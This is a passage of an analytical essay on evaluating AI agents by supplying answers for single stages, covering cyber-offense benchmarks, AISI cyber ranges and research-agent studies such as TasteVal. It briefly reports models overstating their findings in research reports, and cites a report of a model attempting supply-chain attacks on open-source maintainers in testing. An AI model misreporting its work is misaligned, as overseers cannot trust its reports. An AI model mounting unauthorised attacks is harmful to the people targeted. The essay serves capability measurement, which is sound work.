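| Lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| Step-by-step templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| All of the above, with an index | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

The guidance covers whole classes of problem and doesn't contain the answer to any stage, so this is not an oracle substitution. It tests the related idea that an agent fails because it doesn't know the right procedure. If that were the main obstacle, supplying the procedure should help a lot.

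*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, reanalyses these runs and presents them as a negative result. Sixty times as much guidance text brought a gain of 8.9 points (95% confidence interval −6.8 to +24.6). If guidance made no difference, the four conditions would still differ at least this much about 71% of the time.

The researchers attribute this result to what they call feedback bandwidth. The agent's tools reject malformed commands and return results quickly in a strict format, so the agent learns from its own mistakes what it could have read in a manual. They argue that guidance should matter more where feedback is slow or vague, as in much healthcare work.

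The idea is reasonable, but these 180 runs can't test it because they all used the same tools, so there is nothing to compare the good feedback with. Hugglestone and colleagues say so and propose an experiment comparing the strict tools with an ordinary command line.

A simpler explanation is that most of the challenges were too easy. The agent solved nine of the 15 on every attempt in every condition, so guidance could not raise its success rate on those. On the other six, the success rate rose from 44% with tool descriptions alone to 67% with all the guidance, but with 18 runs in each condition, the increase could be due to chance. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a ceiling effect.

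Other work also weakens the claim that guidance hardly matters in this field. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents similar packages of expert guidance for 87 tasks and checked that the packages did not contain the solutions. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, which are mostly defensive, it rose from 29.5% to 48.4%.

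Chacko and colleagues compare their result with an earlier version of SkillsBench, citing its figures for healthcare, manufacturing and software engineering but not for cybersecurity. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives the cybersecurity figure as a gain of 23.2 points. Both that gain and the later one of 18.9 points are within the confidence interval of the "negative" result.

The difference shrinks further when the gains are measured relative to the room for improvement. Full guidance removed four of the ten failures in the capture-the-flag study, or 40%, while the corresponding average in SkillsBench was 25.5%. The capture-the-flag figure is weak evidence because it rests on four runs, but it does not suggest that guidance is useless.

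Three of those four extra successes came from one memory-corruption challenge, which the agent failed nine times with less guidance and then solved in all three attempts with full guidance. On another challenge the extra text seems to have hurt, and successes fell from three to one. On a third, the agent never succeeded without guidance, but did so twice with the templates alone and once in three attempts with full guidance. Full guidance therefore did worse than the templates but better than nothing, although the reanalysis says in its abstract that guidance made performance worse on this challenge.

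### What a few dozen runs can establish

All three studies have small samples, and the usual formulas for error bars make small samples look more precise than they are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked this with simulated tests in which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, error bars that should contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the proportion was lower with fewer questions. They advise against using the standard formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

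The formula fails when every run has the same result. Three successes in three attempts give a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies no uncertainty about the agent's success rate. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives a range of 44% to 100% for three successes in three attempts and 0% to 56% for none. These ranges overlap, so even the largest change in the capture-the-flag study, from none out of three to three out of three, is weak evidence on its own.

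PentestEval's 36 runs give less information than 36 independent runs would, because if a target is easy, all three runs on it will probably succeed. Statisticians can correct for such grouping, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual corrections also underestimate the uncertainty when there are only a few groups, and PentestEval has 12, one for each target.

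A rough calculation makes it fairly safe to say that the correct answers in PentestEval helped. Taking the reported rates at face value, three correct answers together raised the success rate by 0.36, or 13 more successful runs. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of this gain would be about 0.11, and the gain would be more than three times that. If the three runs on each target always agreed, the standard error would be 0.19, and the gain would be a little under twice that. The same 12 targets appear in every condition, so comparing each target with itself across conditions would probably make the estimate more precise.

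PentestEval has too few runs to divide that gain reliably among the stages. The gains for gathering, filtering and decision-making amount to seven runs, one run and five runs. Gathering and decision-making differ by only two runs, and the reported rates already fall short of the counts by at least two runs in each of the three conditions with supplied answers. PentestEval would need about 96 independent runs in each condition for the 0.14 gain for decision-making to be twice its standard error, and more than 2,000 for the filtering gain. New targets would contribute more to that total than further attempts at the same twelve.

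## Frontier cyber tests that give models part of the answer

Several larger tests of hacking ability also vary how much the agent knows at the start. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 vulnerabilities, compared with PentestEval's 12 targets. Some designers provide help so they can give partial credit to agents that fail the hard tasks, and others do so to imitate attackers who have already read about a flaw. The help ranges from leading questions to the exact lines of code that contain the flaw, so scores with help need careful interpretation.

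### From leading questions to the repaired code

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collected 40 tasks from professional-level capture-the-flag competitions. The fastest human teams had taken between two minutes and almost 25 hours to solve them. Without help, the models of 2024 solved only tasks that the fastest team had finished within 11 minutes, so *Cybench* also splits each task into a series of questions, the last of which asks for the hidden text. The agent gets a limited number of actions and one answer per question before moving on. Only the last question counts toward its guided score, so that score can be compared with the unguided one.

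The questions are hints, but they can also give away answers. In the paper's example, GPT-4o had to say which of a program's files contained a certain flaw, and it chose the wrong one. The next question asked about a detail of the flawed file and gave its name. GPT-4o answered that question and the rest correctly, and got full marks in guided mode despite failing to find the file.

The order of the questions also gives the agent part of a plan. The questions may also serve as reminders, since the Cybench agent's memory held only its opening instructions and the last three rounds of actions and results. A guided agent may also be allowed a different total number of actions from an unguided one, because the limit applies to each question separately. A higher guided score could come from any of these differences, so it does not identify one weak subskill.

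*CVE-Bench* (2025) tests agents on known flaws in web applications under two conditions. In the zero-day condition, which imitates an attack through an unpublished flaw, the agent gets no information about the flaw. In the one-day condition, it gets the general description from the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue. This saves the agent much of the work of identifying the flaw, but it still has to work out how to exploit it.

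In the main task of *CyberGym* (2025), the agent gets a program's code and a description of a flaw in it, and has to write a test that reproduces the flaw. The agent doesn't need to discover that the flaw exists, but it still has to find where it is in the code and how to trigger it. Evaluators can also change how much information the agent gets.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) borrows this idea and has three levels of information for each of two kinds of task. In website attacks, the agent first gets only the site's address, then a list of the pages that contain flaws, then the type of each flaw. In tasks that involve spreading through a network, the agent starts with one entry point, then gets a map of the network, then the names of specific vulnerabilities along with hints.

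*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, and has separate pass-or-fail tasks for detecting, exploiting and repairing the flaws, according to *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). An agent that is bad at detecting flaws can therefore still show how well it exploits them. *ExploitBench* itself supplies a short description of a flaw and the patch that repaired it, which points to the faulty lines.

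| Test | Information supplied | Work it replaces | Full answer or hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, guided | Questions leading to the goal | Planning, and sometimes finding the flaw | Hint |
| *CVE-Bench*, one-day | General description of the flaw | Identifying the flaw | Partial answer |
| *CyberGym*, main task | Description of the flaw | Discovering that the flaw exists | Partial answer |
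| *AgentCyberRange*, website, middle level | List of flawed pages | Searching the site | Full answer |
| *AgentCyberRange*, website, top level | Type of each flaw as well | Diagnosis | Partial answer |
| *AgentCyberRange*, network, middle level | Map of the network | Mapping | Full answer |
| *AgentCyberRange*, network, top level | Named vulnerabilities and hints as well | Diagnosis and some of the exploitation | Full answer plus hints |
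| ExploitBench | Description and patch | Finding the flaw | Full answer |

The levels in *AgentCyberRange* work like cumulative substitution, because each adds to the one before. The middle level for websites is the easiest to interpret. There the agent learns where to look but not what it will find, so the improvement over the lowest level should mostly reflect the value of better searching. The top level for networks is harder to interpret, because an agent that does better there may have lacked a diagnosis or may have needed the hints.

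### Old scores with help and new scores without it

Comparing an older model's assisted score with a newer model's unassisted score on the same tasks would show whether newer models have learned to do the work that evaluators once did for them.

CVE-Bench comes fairly close to measuring a substitution gain, because it tests agents with and without a description of the flaw. According to a table in *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of cybersecurity agents, the best agents in March 2025 exploited 8.0% of the flaws without the description and 7.0% with it. On a more lenient measure, the rates were 10.0% without it and 12.5% with it. Each figure is the best result among three agents, and a different agent may have come first in each condition, so subtracting one from the other does not give any particular agent's substitution gain.

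Still, the description does not seem to have helped much. Masking could explain this, because an agent that can't exploit a flaw gains nothing from a description of it. Alternatively, the description may have been too general. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

OpenAI later reported a CVE-Bench score for GPT-5.3-Codex without the description, but it is not comparable with the older scores from tests that included the description. OpenAI used its own test conditions, and an audit had meanwhile found problems with the validity of the benchmark's original design. *CyberEvolver* uses a later version because of those problems and warns that the results in its table do not come from one controlled comparison.

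CyberGym has a similar problem. It gives agents a description of each vulnerability, and with that help the best agents of June 2025 reproduced about 20% of them. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to discovering a flaw, demonstrating it and repairing it. It also has its own set of 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, so a score on it would differ from the earlier 20% because of the new vulnerabilities and the added repair step, as well as the missing description.

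There is better evidence that models can now both discover and exploit flaws. Epoch AI concluded in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, based on several independent benchmarks, that the leading models can find flaws in real software and use them to break into realistic systems. But without matched scores, it is hard to say whether discovery or exploitation limited earlier models.

### A ladder of partial achievements

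Lee and Brumley had a different complaint about existing tests, that a single pass or fail doesn't show how far an agent got. They chose 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and defined 16 achievements in five tiers. The agent has to reach the flawed code, trigger the flaw, and gain limited control inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such attacks. It then has to extend its control beyond the sandbox, and finally take over the program and run its own code.

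Automatic checks confirm each achievement, so the agent can't get credit just by claiming success. Lee and Brumley call these checks "oracles", but the checks only verify the agent's work and don't supply any of it.

The researchers gave nine models three runs on each flaw, with up to 300 rounds of thinking and action per run. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached a tier at least once:

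| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside sandbox | Control beyond sandbox | Ran its own code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
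| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model reached nearly all the flawed code, but this mostly required reading the patch, so Lee and Brumley sensibly treat reaching the code as a minimum rather than a result.

The ladder's upper rungs are much more informative than a success rate would be. Eight of the nine models have a final score of zero, but of these, Haiku rarely triggered a flaw, while Gemini gained some control on 16 flaws and never got past the sandbox.

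Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not public, gained control inside the sandbox on 35 of the 41 flaws and beyond it on 21. It therefore stopped at the sandbox on at least 14 flaws, the largest drop anywhere on its ladder. The other strong models stopped at the same place far more often. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no boundary of this kind, but they base that on the 21 flaws where it got beyond the sandbox, which leaves out every flaw where it stopped there.

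The ladder doesn't measure how a model would have done above the rung where it stopped. Opus 4.7 never got beyond the sandbox, so we don't know whether it could do the last part of the attack, just as we couldn't judge the arithmetic of a museum agent that never found the right documents. Only a test that supplied the missing step could measure that ability. ExploitBench supplies an answer only at the bottom of the ladder, where the patch replaces the search for the flaw, and the agent must do everything above that itself.

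Even Mythos Preview's results don't settle how well it would do past the sandbox in general. It ran its own code on 18 of the 21 flaws (86%) where it got past the sandbox. The other 20 flaws are probably harder, so its success rate on those might be lower if someone got it past the sandbox.

The rung where a model stops can also depend on the scaffold. In a second set of runs, the scaffold sent the model standard reminders to submit what it had after fifty rounds without a submission, to concentrate on the best achievement still within reach when three quarters of its budget was gone, and to continue if it stopped early. The reminders contained no technical help, but GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini's total fell from 16 to 8, with about three times as many connection failures cutting runs short.

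The increase for GPT-5.5 suggests its original total understated its skill. Lee and Brumley argue that a shortage of rounds does not explain why most models failed, because failed runs ended with very different amounts of budget left. But they added the reminders after seeing some models stop early, so an unused budget may mean the model gave up.

GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox on two flaws without the reminders and on one with them, even though it reached the rung below on nine more flaws with the reminders. This is some evidence that the sandbox was a separate obstacle and not just a stage the model seldom reached, although those nine flaws may have been unusually difficult. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when it worked in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, where an average run cost $10 instead of $51.

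In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Mythos Preview had led in May, running its own code on 44% of the flaws. Because the benchmark supplies the patch, this improvement shows progress at exploiting flaws but doesn't measure the ability to find them. Evidence about finding flaws comes from other sources, including the expert assessments behind Astra's Critical rating.

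An average position on a ladder can be misleading too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts the steps an agent completes on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

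Most of that six-step lead comes from the three complete runs. They account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. Those seven runs alone would have given little reason to expect that the model could finish.

### The accidental head start in Zero Energy

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports results from AISI's hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted attack route, so the agent had to find one that the designers had not intended.

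GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded, though AISI thinks it might have with more time or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

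AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on. The network had automated security controls but no staff to detect and respond to attacks. The runs therefore don't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once a defender noticed them.

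A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login credentials, and AISI judged their starting position to be roughly that of an intruder who had already broken into part of the network.

This was an accidental and partial oracle substitution. The mistake gave the models part of the access they needed to get in, and they did everything after that themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Wilson interval 76% to 100%), which suggests that none of the later stages was much of an obstacle for it in this network. But the experiment has no baseline from outside the network, so there is no way to calculate how much the extra access helped. Without it, the models might have got in easily or failed at the first step every time.

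AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. That is a reasonable reading of what the models did once they had a foothold, but the condition in OpenAI's framework covers an attack from start to finish, and the setup error leaves part of the start untested.

The error affects comparisons with earlier results less. AISI designed its previous ranges to start when the attacker first gains access to the network, so a foothold does not by itself make Zero Energy easier than those ranges. The foothold also can't easily explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same improved starting position as the two Astra models and still failed on Zero Energy. Epoch AI noted that Sol consistently took over one of AISI's other simulated company networks.

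AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. If everything else stays the same, the difference between the two success rates will be the substitution gain for getting in. That gain may not carry over to real companies, because Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. An attacker therefore has fewer ways in, but also less to search through afterwards.

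## Research agents: ideas, experiments, code and judgement

An evaluator who gives a hacking agent a map of a network can check that the map is right. Few stages of research produce output that is as easy to check, because often nobody knows whether an idea works until someone has spent weeks trying it. Researchers also move back and forth between stages, so there is no fixed order in which to replace the stages.

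Experts disagree about research ideas, so their opinions are an imperfect substitute for an answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, the researchers' preferences between proposals agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and only judgements made with strong confidence were kept. It reached 77% when the comparison was also limited to the 92 pairs of proposals with a large difference in score. On these pairs, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance, with a margin of error of about ten points for each model. The labels also record which proposal the researchers preferred, which may not be the one that would have worked.

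*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used later publications as the answer key. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, and the researchers compared these with what people in the same four fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This key has a different flaw, which is that a good idea counts as a miss if nobody pursued it in 2026.

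Evaluators of research agents therefore rarely supply a correct answer. More often they keep one stage the same for everybody, or have people do it, and compare the results.

### Designing experiments with someone else's coder

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates experiment design from programming. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It sets the problem in advance, so it tests only design and interpretation.

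It has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that future models can't train on them. They published one task that they decided not to use. It provides about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and the researcher must choose 500 million of them to train a small model. The better that model predicts good text in all nine languages, the higher the score.

The model under test, called the Researcher, can read the task files and search the web. It can't write or run experiment code, so it describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, carries out the experiment on a single H100 AI chip and writes a report. Before the Coder starts, another model checks the description and rejects it if it dictates code or leaves research decisions to the Coder. A further check removes any advice from the Coder's reports.

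Each run has 40 hours of chip time and at most 120 hours overall. The Researcher sees every solution's score on a validation set and finally chooses one solution. The run's result is that solution's score on a hidden test set.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. The experts worked with the same budget and through the same Coder, which wasn't told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

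The main measure is the compute multiplier,

M = (chip time the expert needs to reach score s) / (chip time the model needs to reach score s),

where s is the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, M is 2. Each model made six attempts at each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the multipliers over attempts and then over tasks. To place models far from human level on the same scale, they compared them with other models first. They also report how far above a naive solution each model finished, relative to the expert:

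| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Final result (expert = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

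Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best expert attempt. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because it sets a model's average run against the best of about three human attempts. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changes its result. The interval is wide mainly because there are few tasks, and the multipliers often differ enormously across them.

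Most of Opus 5.5's advantage over the experts is speed. It matched them in less than half the chip time, but its final result was only 14% further above the naive solution than theirs. A ceiling on scores probably doesn't explain the small gap, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose best possible score is far beyond what experts achieve. Speed has also improved faster than final results. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final result has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

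### What the fixed coder hides

Because every Researcher has the same Coder, a model can't do well on TasteVal just by being a better programmer. GPT-4 directs a programmer far more capable than itself and still makes almost no progress, which is good evidence that it is bad at designing experiments.

The design doesn't measure how much programming limits each model. To measure that, evaluators would have to compare, for example, GPT-5's score when it writes its own code with its score when Opus 4.8 writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn ran such a comparison only for Opus 4.8, which wrote the code in both conditions. Its multiplier was 0.84 when the work was divided between agents and 0.80 when a single agent did everything.

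They conclude that dividing the work doesn't noticeably hold a model back. The data are consistent with that, but also with the division making Opus 4.8 31% less efficient or 67% more efficient. Dividing the work did change how the model went about the task. The single agent did about three times as many training runs as the divided setup and checked its score about half as often.

Separating the roles also keeps the Researcher from seeing what a programmer would notice, such as a strange line in the data or a step that takes too long. The experts seem to have felt this loss more than the models did. Researchers could ask another model about the Coder's progress, and the experts typically asked 28 questions per run. Nearly a third of the model runs included no questions, and the rest typically had four. The checking model also rejected an average of 5.6 human proposals per run, mostly for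 being too vague, but only 0.5 from Opus 5.5. Rejections used no chip time. Still, people who usually write their own code might do better without a go-between, so the 2.3 may not hold against experts who do their own coding.

### Testing ideas by carrying them out

If competent people carry out both a weak idea and a strong one, the difference in the results should come mostly from the ideas. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) used people this way. In an earlier study by the same group, expert reviewers had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, from either a person or the model. Each spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

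The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. With so few projects, the larger fall is better established than the new ranking. The result still shows why scoring the idea stage on its own is risky. Reviewers who saw only the proposals had overrated the model's ideas compared with the human ones, and a benchmark based on their opinions would have had the same bias.

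In some software work, evaluators can come closer to supplying the idea itself, because public code archives record how programmers have refactored, or reorganised, their programs. In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) collected 100 large refactorings, which changed 91.5 files on average. They tested whether agents could carry out a refactoring when told what to do, and whether they would choose the same one as the programmers when told only which area to improve.

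An agent gets credit only if the program's tests still pass. Its score then depends on how many of the code patterns that the human programmers removed or introduced it also removes or introduces. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study but now an old one, Thillen and colleagues' slides for *CodeTaste* and their paper give these levels of agreement:

| Instructions to GPT-5.2 | Agreement with the human refactoring |
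| --- | --- |
| Improve this area | 7.9% |
| Write a plan for this area, then carry it out | 15.1% |
| Write five plans, then carry out the one the oracle picks | 20.6% |
| Carry out this detailed description of the human change | 69.6% |

The paper's results section gives slightly lower figures for the first three conditions (7.7%, 14.1% and 19.4%), but the pattern is the same. Planning without outside help nearly doubled the agreement. The oracle, a model that knew what the human programmers had done, added 5.5 points by choosing among GPT-5.2's plans. A full description added 49 more, so the lack of a plan close enough to the human one was apparently a bigger problem than poor selection among the five.

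The 5.5-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of selection either, because the agent wrote one plan in one condition and five in the other, and asking for five can change the plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.2% with a single plan and 9.7% when the oracle chose from five, which would be odd if the plans were equally good. Letting the agent pick from its own five plans would have separated the two effects.

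The detailed descriptions also reveal what the programmers wanted, as the hidden tests did in *ORACLE-SWE*. They average about 1,900 characters, while the open instructions average 38. Someone told to "improve internal organization and naming" could do good work that looks nothing like the original change. Thillen and colleagues say they can't predict what a realistic upper bound would be, and no human programmer attempted the open tasks for comparison. Some of the low score must come from reasonable disagreement, but not all of it. In one case, an agent asked to improve a program's organisation and naming only corrected spelling mistakes in the names.

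### Knowing which result to trust

Research agents often produce dozens of solutions and submit one. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan, Josifoski and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2025) measured how much agents would gain by always submitting their best solution. The agents worked on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle machine-learning competitions scored by how often an agent would have won a medal. They chose their final solution by its score on validation data. Choosing by the true test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on how the agent searched for solutions.

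This is an oracle substitution at the last stage, so the oracle's answer can't leak into later work. But the gain is larger than any real agent could achieve. If 50 solutions were equally good, one would still have the highest test score by luck, and the oracle would pick it. An agent with excellent judgement but no access to the test couldn't know which one to pick.

The agents in that study are old, and newer models may choose better. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the test score of the solution each Researcher chose with the best test score among all its solutions. This gap was smallest for the weakest and strongest models. Weak models probably lose little because their solutions are all similar. Strong models seem able to choose well, at least in TasteVal, where tasks are designed to have clear and reliable scoring.

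Real research seldom has such scoring. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn took away the validation data, the validation scores and the exact scoring rule, leaving only a general description of the goal. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the much weaker Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. This test reverses oracle substitution, because it removes a source of correct feedback instead of adding one. With only four tasks, chance could explain either drop. The experts didn't attempt these versions, so we don't know whether people would have lost as much efficiency.

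The records of the runs point to a more specific weakness, which is that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a result would hold. The people with the strongest runs first measured how much a score varies when nothing has changed, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 still did about as well as the experts, so its failure to repeat experiments can't have hurt its results much where scores are reliable. It could matter far more in a project where nobody supplies a score.

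### Whole research projects

Studies of complete projects are less encouraging than TasteVal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models in the main comparison had seen it. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their findings.

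Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had already been exposed to the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task. This is another accidental substitution, like the extra access in Zero Energy, with the idea as the supplied answer. It suggests having the idea helps but isn't enough. The evidence is weak because newer models are also better in other ways, and a model may not use a method it has been exposed to.

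Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the original authors reviewed and rejected both write-ups. A second model in a different scaffold failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that Kirgis and colleagues, who are part of a Princeton evaluation project called CRUX, recorded their predictions before the runs.

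Two papers are a small sample, and people who have answered a question themselves may judge a different approach too harshly, though they also know better than most people where the question is difficult. The study doesn't measure how much each stage contributed to the rejections, but it makes programming an unlikely explanation for them.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports similar problems in tests at Epoch AI. None of the six recent models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

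### Whether the studies name the same weak subskill

One reading is that agents are short of good ideas. GPT-5.2 could carry out a refactoring far better than it could choose one. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study, the ideas generated by a model lost their lead once people tried them. Epoch AI's agents had money, code and time, but achieved only a small part of the gain that one human idea had produced. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran newer models on a research task without internet access and found that none produced a fundamentally new method.

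TasteVal can also fit this reading, because it gives the models a problem and rewards them for steady progress on it. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions Researchers submitted. Some followed existing recipes, some combined published parts and some modified them, but none contained a newly invented part. Opus 5.5 could therefore be better than experts at this kind of improvement and still be unable to invent what Epoch AI asked for.

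However, the human experts in TasteVal didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified one. Trying to invent a method may be a bad strategy with 40 hours of chip time, so the lack of new methods in TasteVal is weak evidence about whether models are worse at inventing than people.

Agents may instead be bad at judging their own work. This fits the exaggerated reports in Epoch AI's test, the two rejected papers and the models' preference for their own output. It would also explain why the same generation of models can do so well on TasteVal, where they can rely on the validation score for much of the judging. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed that score, efficiency roughly halved.

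This explanation fits the 15% and the 2% less well. An agent with better judgement would have written a more honest report, but the method it found would have been no better. Better judgement could have raised the gain only if the agent had stopped too early because it believed it had succeeded, or had spent its budget following up results that were noise.

The benchmarks give some reason not to combine the readings into one weak subskill called "taste", even though choosing an idea and deciding whether a result is real both require judgement. Opus 5 was near chance at predicting which proposals safety researchers preferred, but as efficient as the best experts at designing experiments (1.29, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.33). Chance or disagreement among the safety researchers could explain part of the contrast. Even so, evaluators shouldn't assume that a good score for one kind of taste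 carries over to another.

Some of the weakness may come from the scaffold rather than the model, because scaffolds differ in what they keep from the record of a long project. An agent whose scaffold drops its failed experiments could look short of ideas or careless with evidence. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed only this part of a research agent in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*. Their simplest version dropped the oldest attempts when it ran out of room. A version that kept a short summary of every attempt, and could reopen any of them in full, did better with all three models on both benchmarks, by 1.6% to 19.2%. The agent received a grade after every attempt and the researchers counted its best score, so they didn't test whether it could choose its best solution.

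Prime Intellect found gaps between models at every stage: which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. That makes it less likely that a single weak subskill explains the gaps. The studies agree that programming is no longer the main obstacle for the strongest agents, at least on projects of this size. I think a shortage of ideas explains Epoch AI's result better than poor judgement does, but poor judgement explains the rejected papers at least as well.

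## Forecasting which improvement crosses a threshold

Evaluators who know which subskill limits an agent can try to forecast which improvement would take it past a threshold. The museum agent answers 30% of its questions unaided and 75% when given the right documents. If the museum requires 60% before letting it answer the public, the agent isn't ready today, but perfect search would take it past the threshold. The museum can therefore watch for models that search better and prepare its staff before one arrives.

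The argument about dangerous capabilities has the same form. If supplying the correct answer for one stage lifts a model past a capability threshold, then a model with the matching subskill should cross it too. This forecast is attractive because it rests on an experiment rather than on someone's opinion of what the model lacks. Evaluators can run the experiment before the better model exists, which gives the developer early warning. The method works even on an agent that never succeeds unaided, provided only one stage is making it fail.

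The argument depends on four assumptions. Real progress at the stage must have much the same effect as a perfect answer, and the other stages must stay as they were. A future model must take the route that the evaluators tested, and the score they measured must correspond to the developer's written threshold.

### Upper bounds and dates

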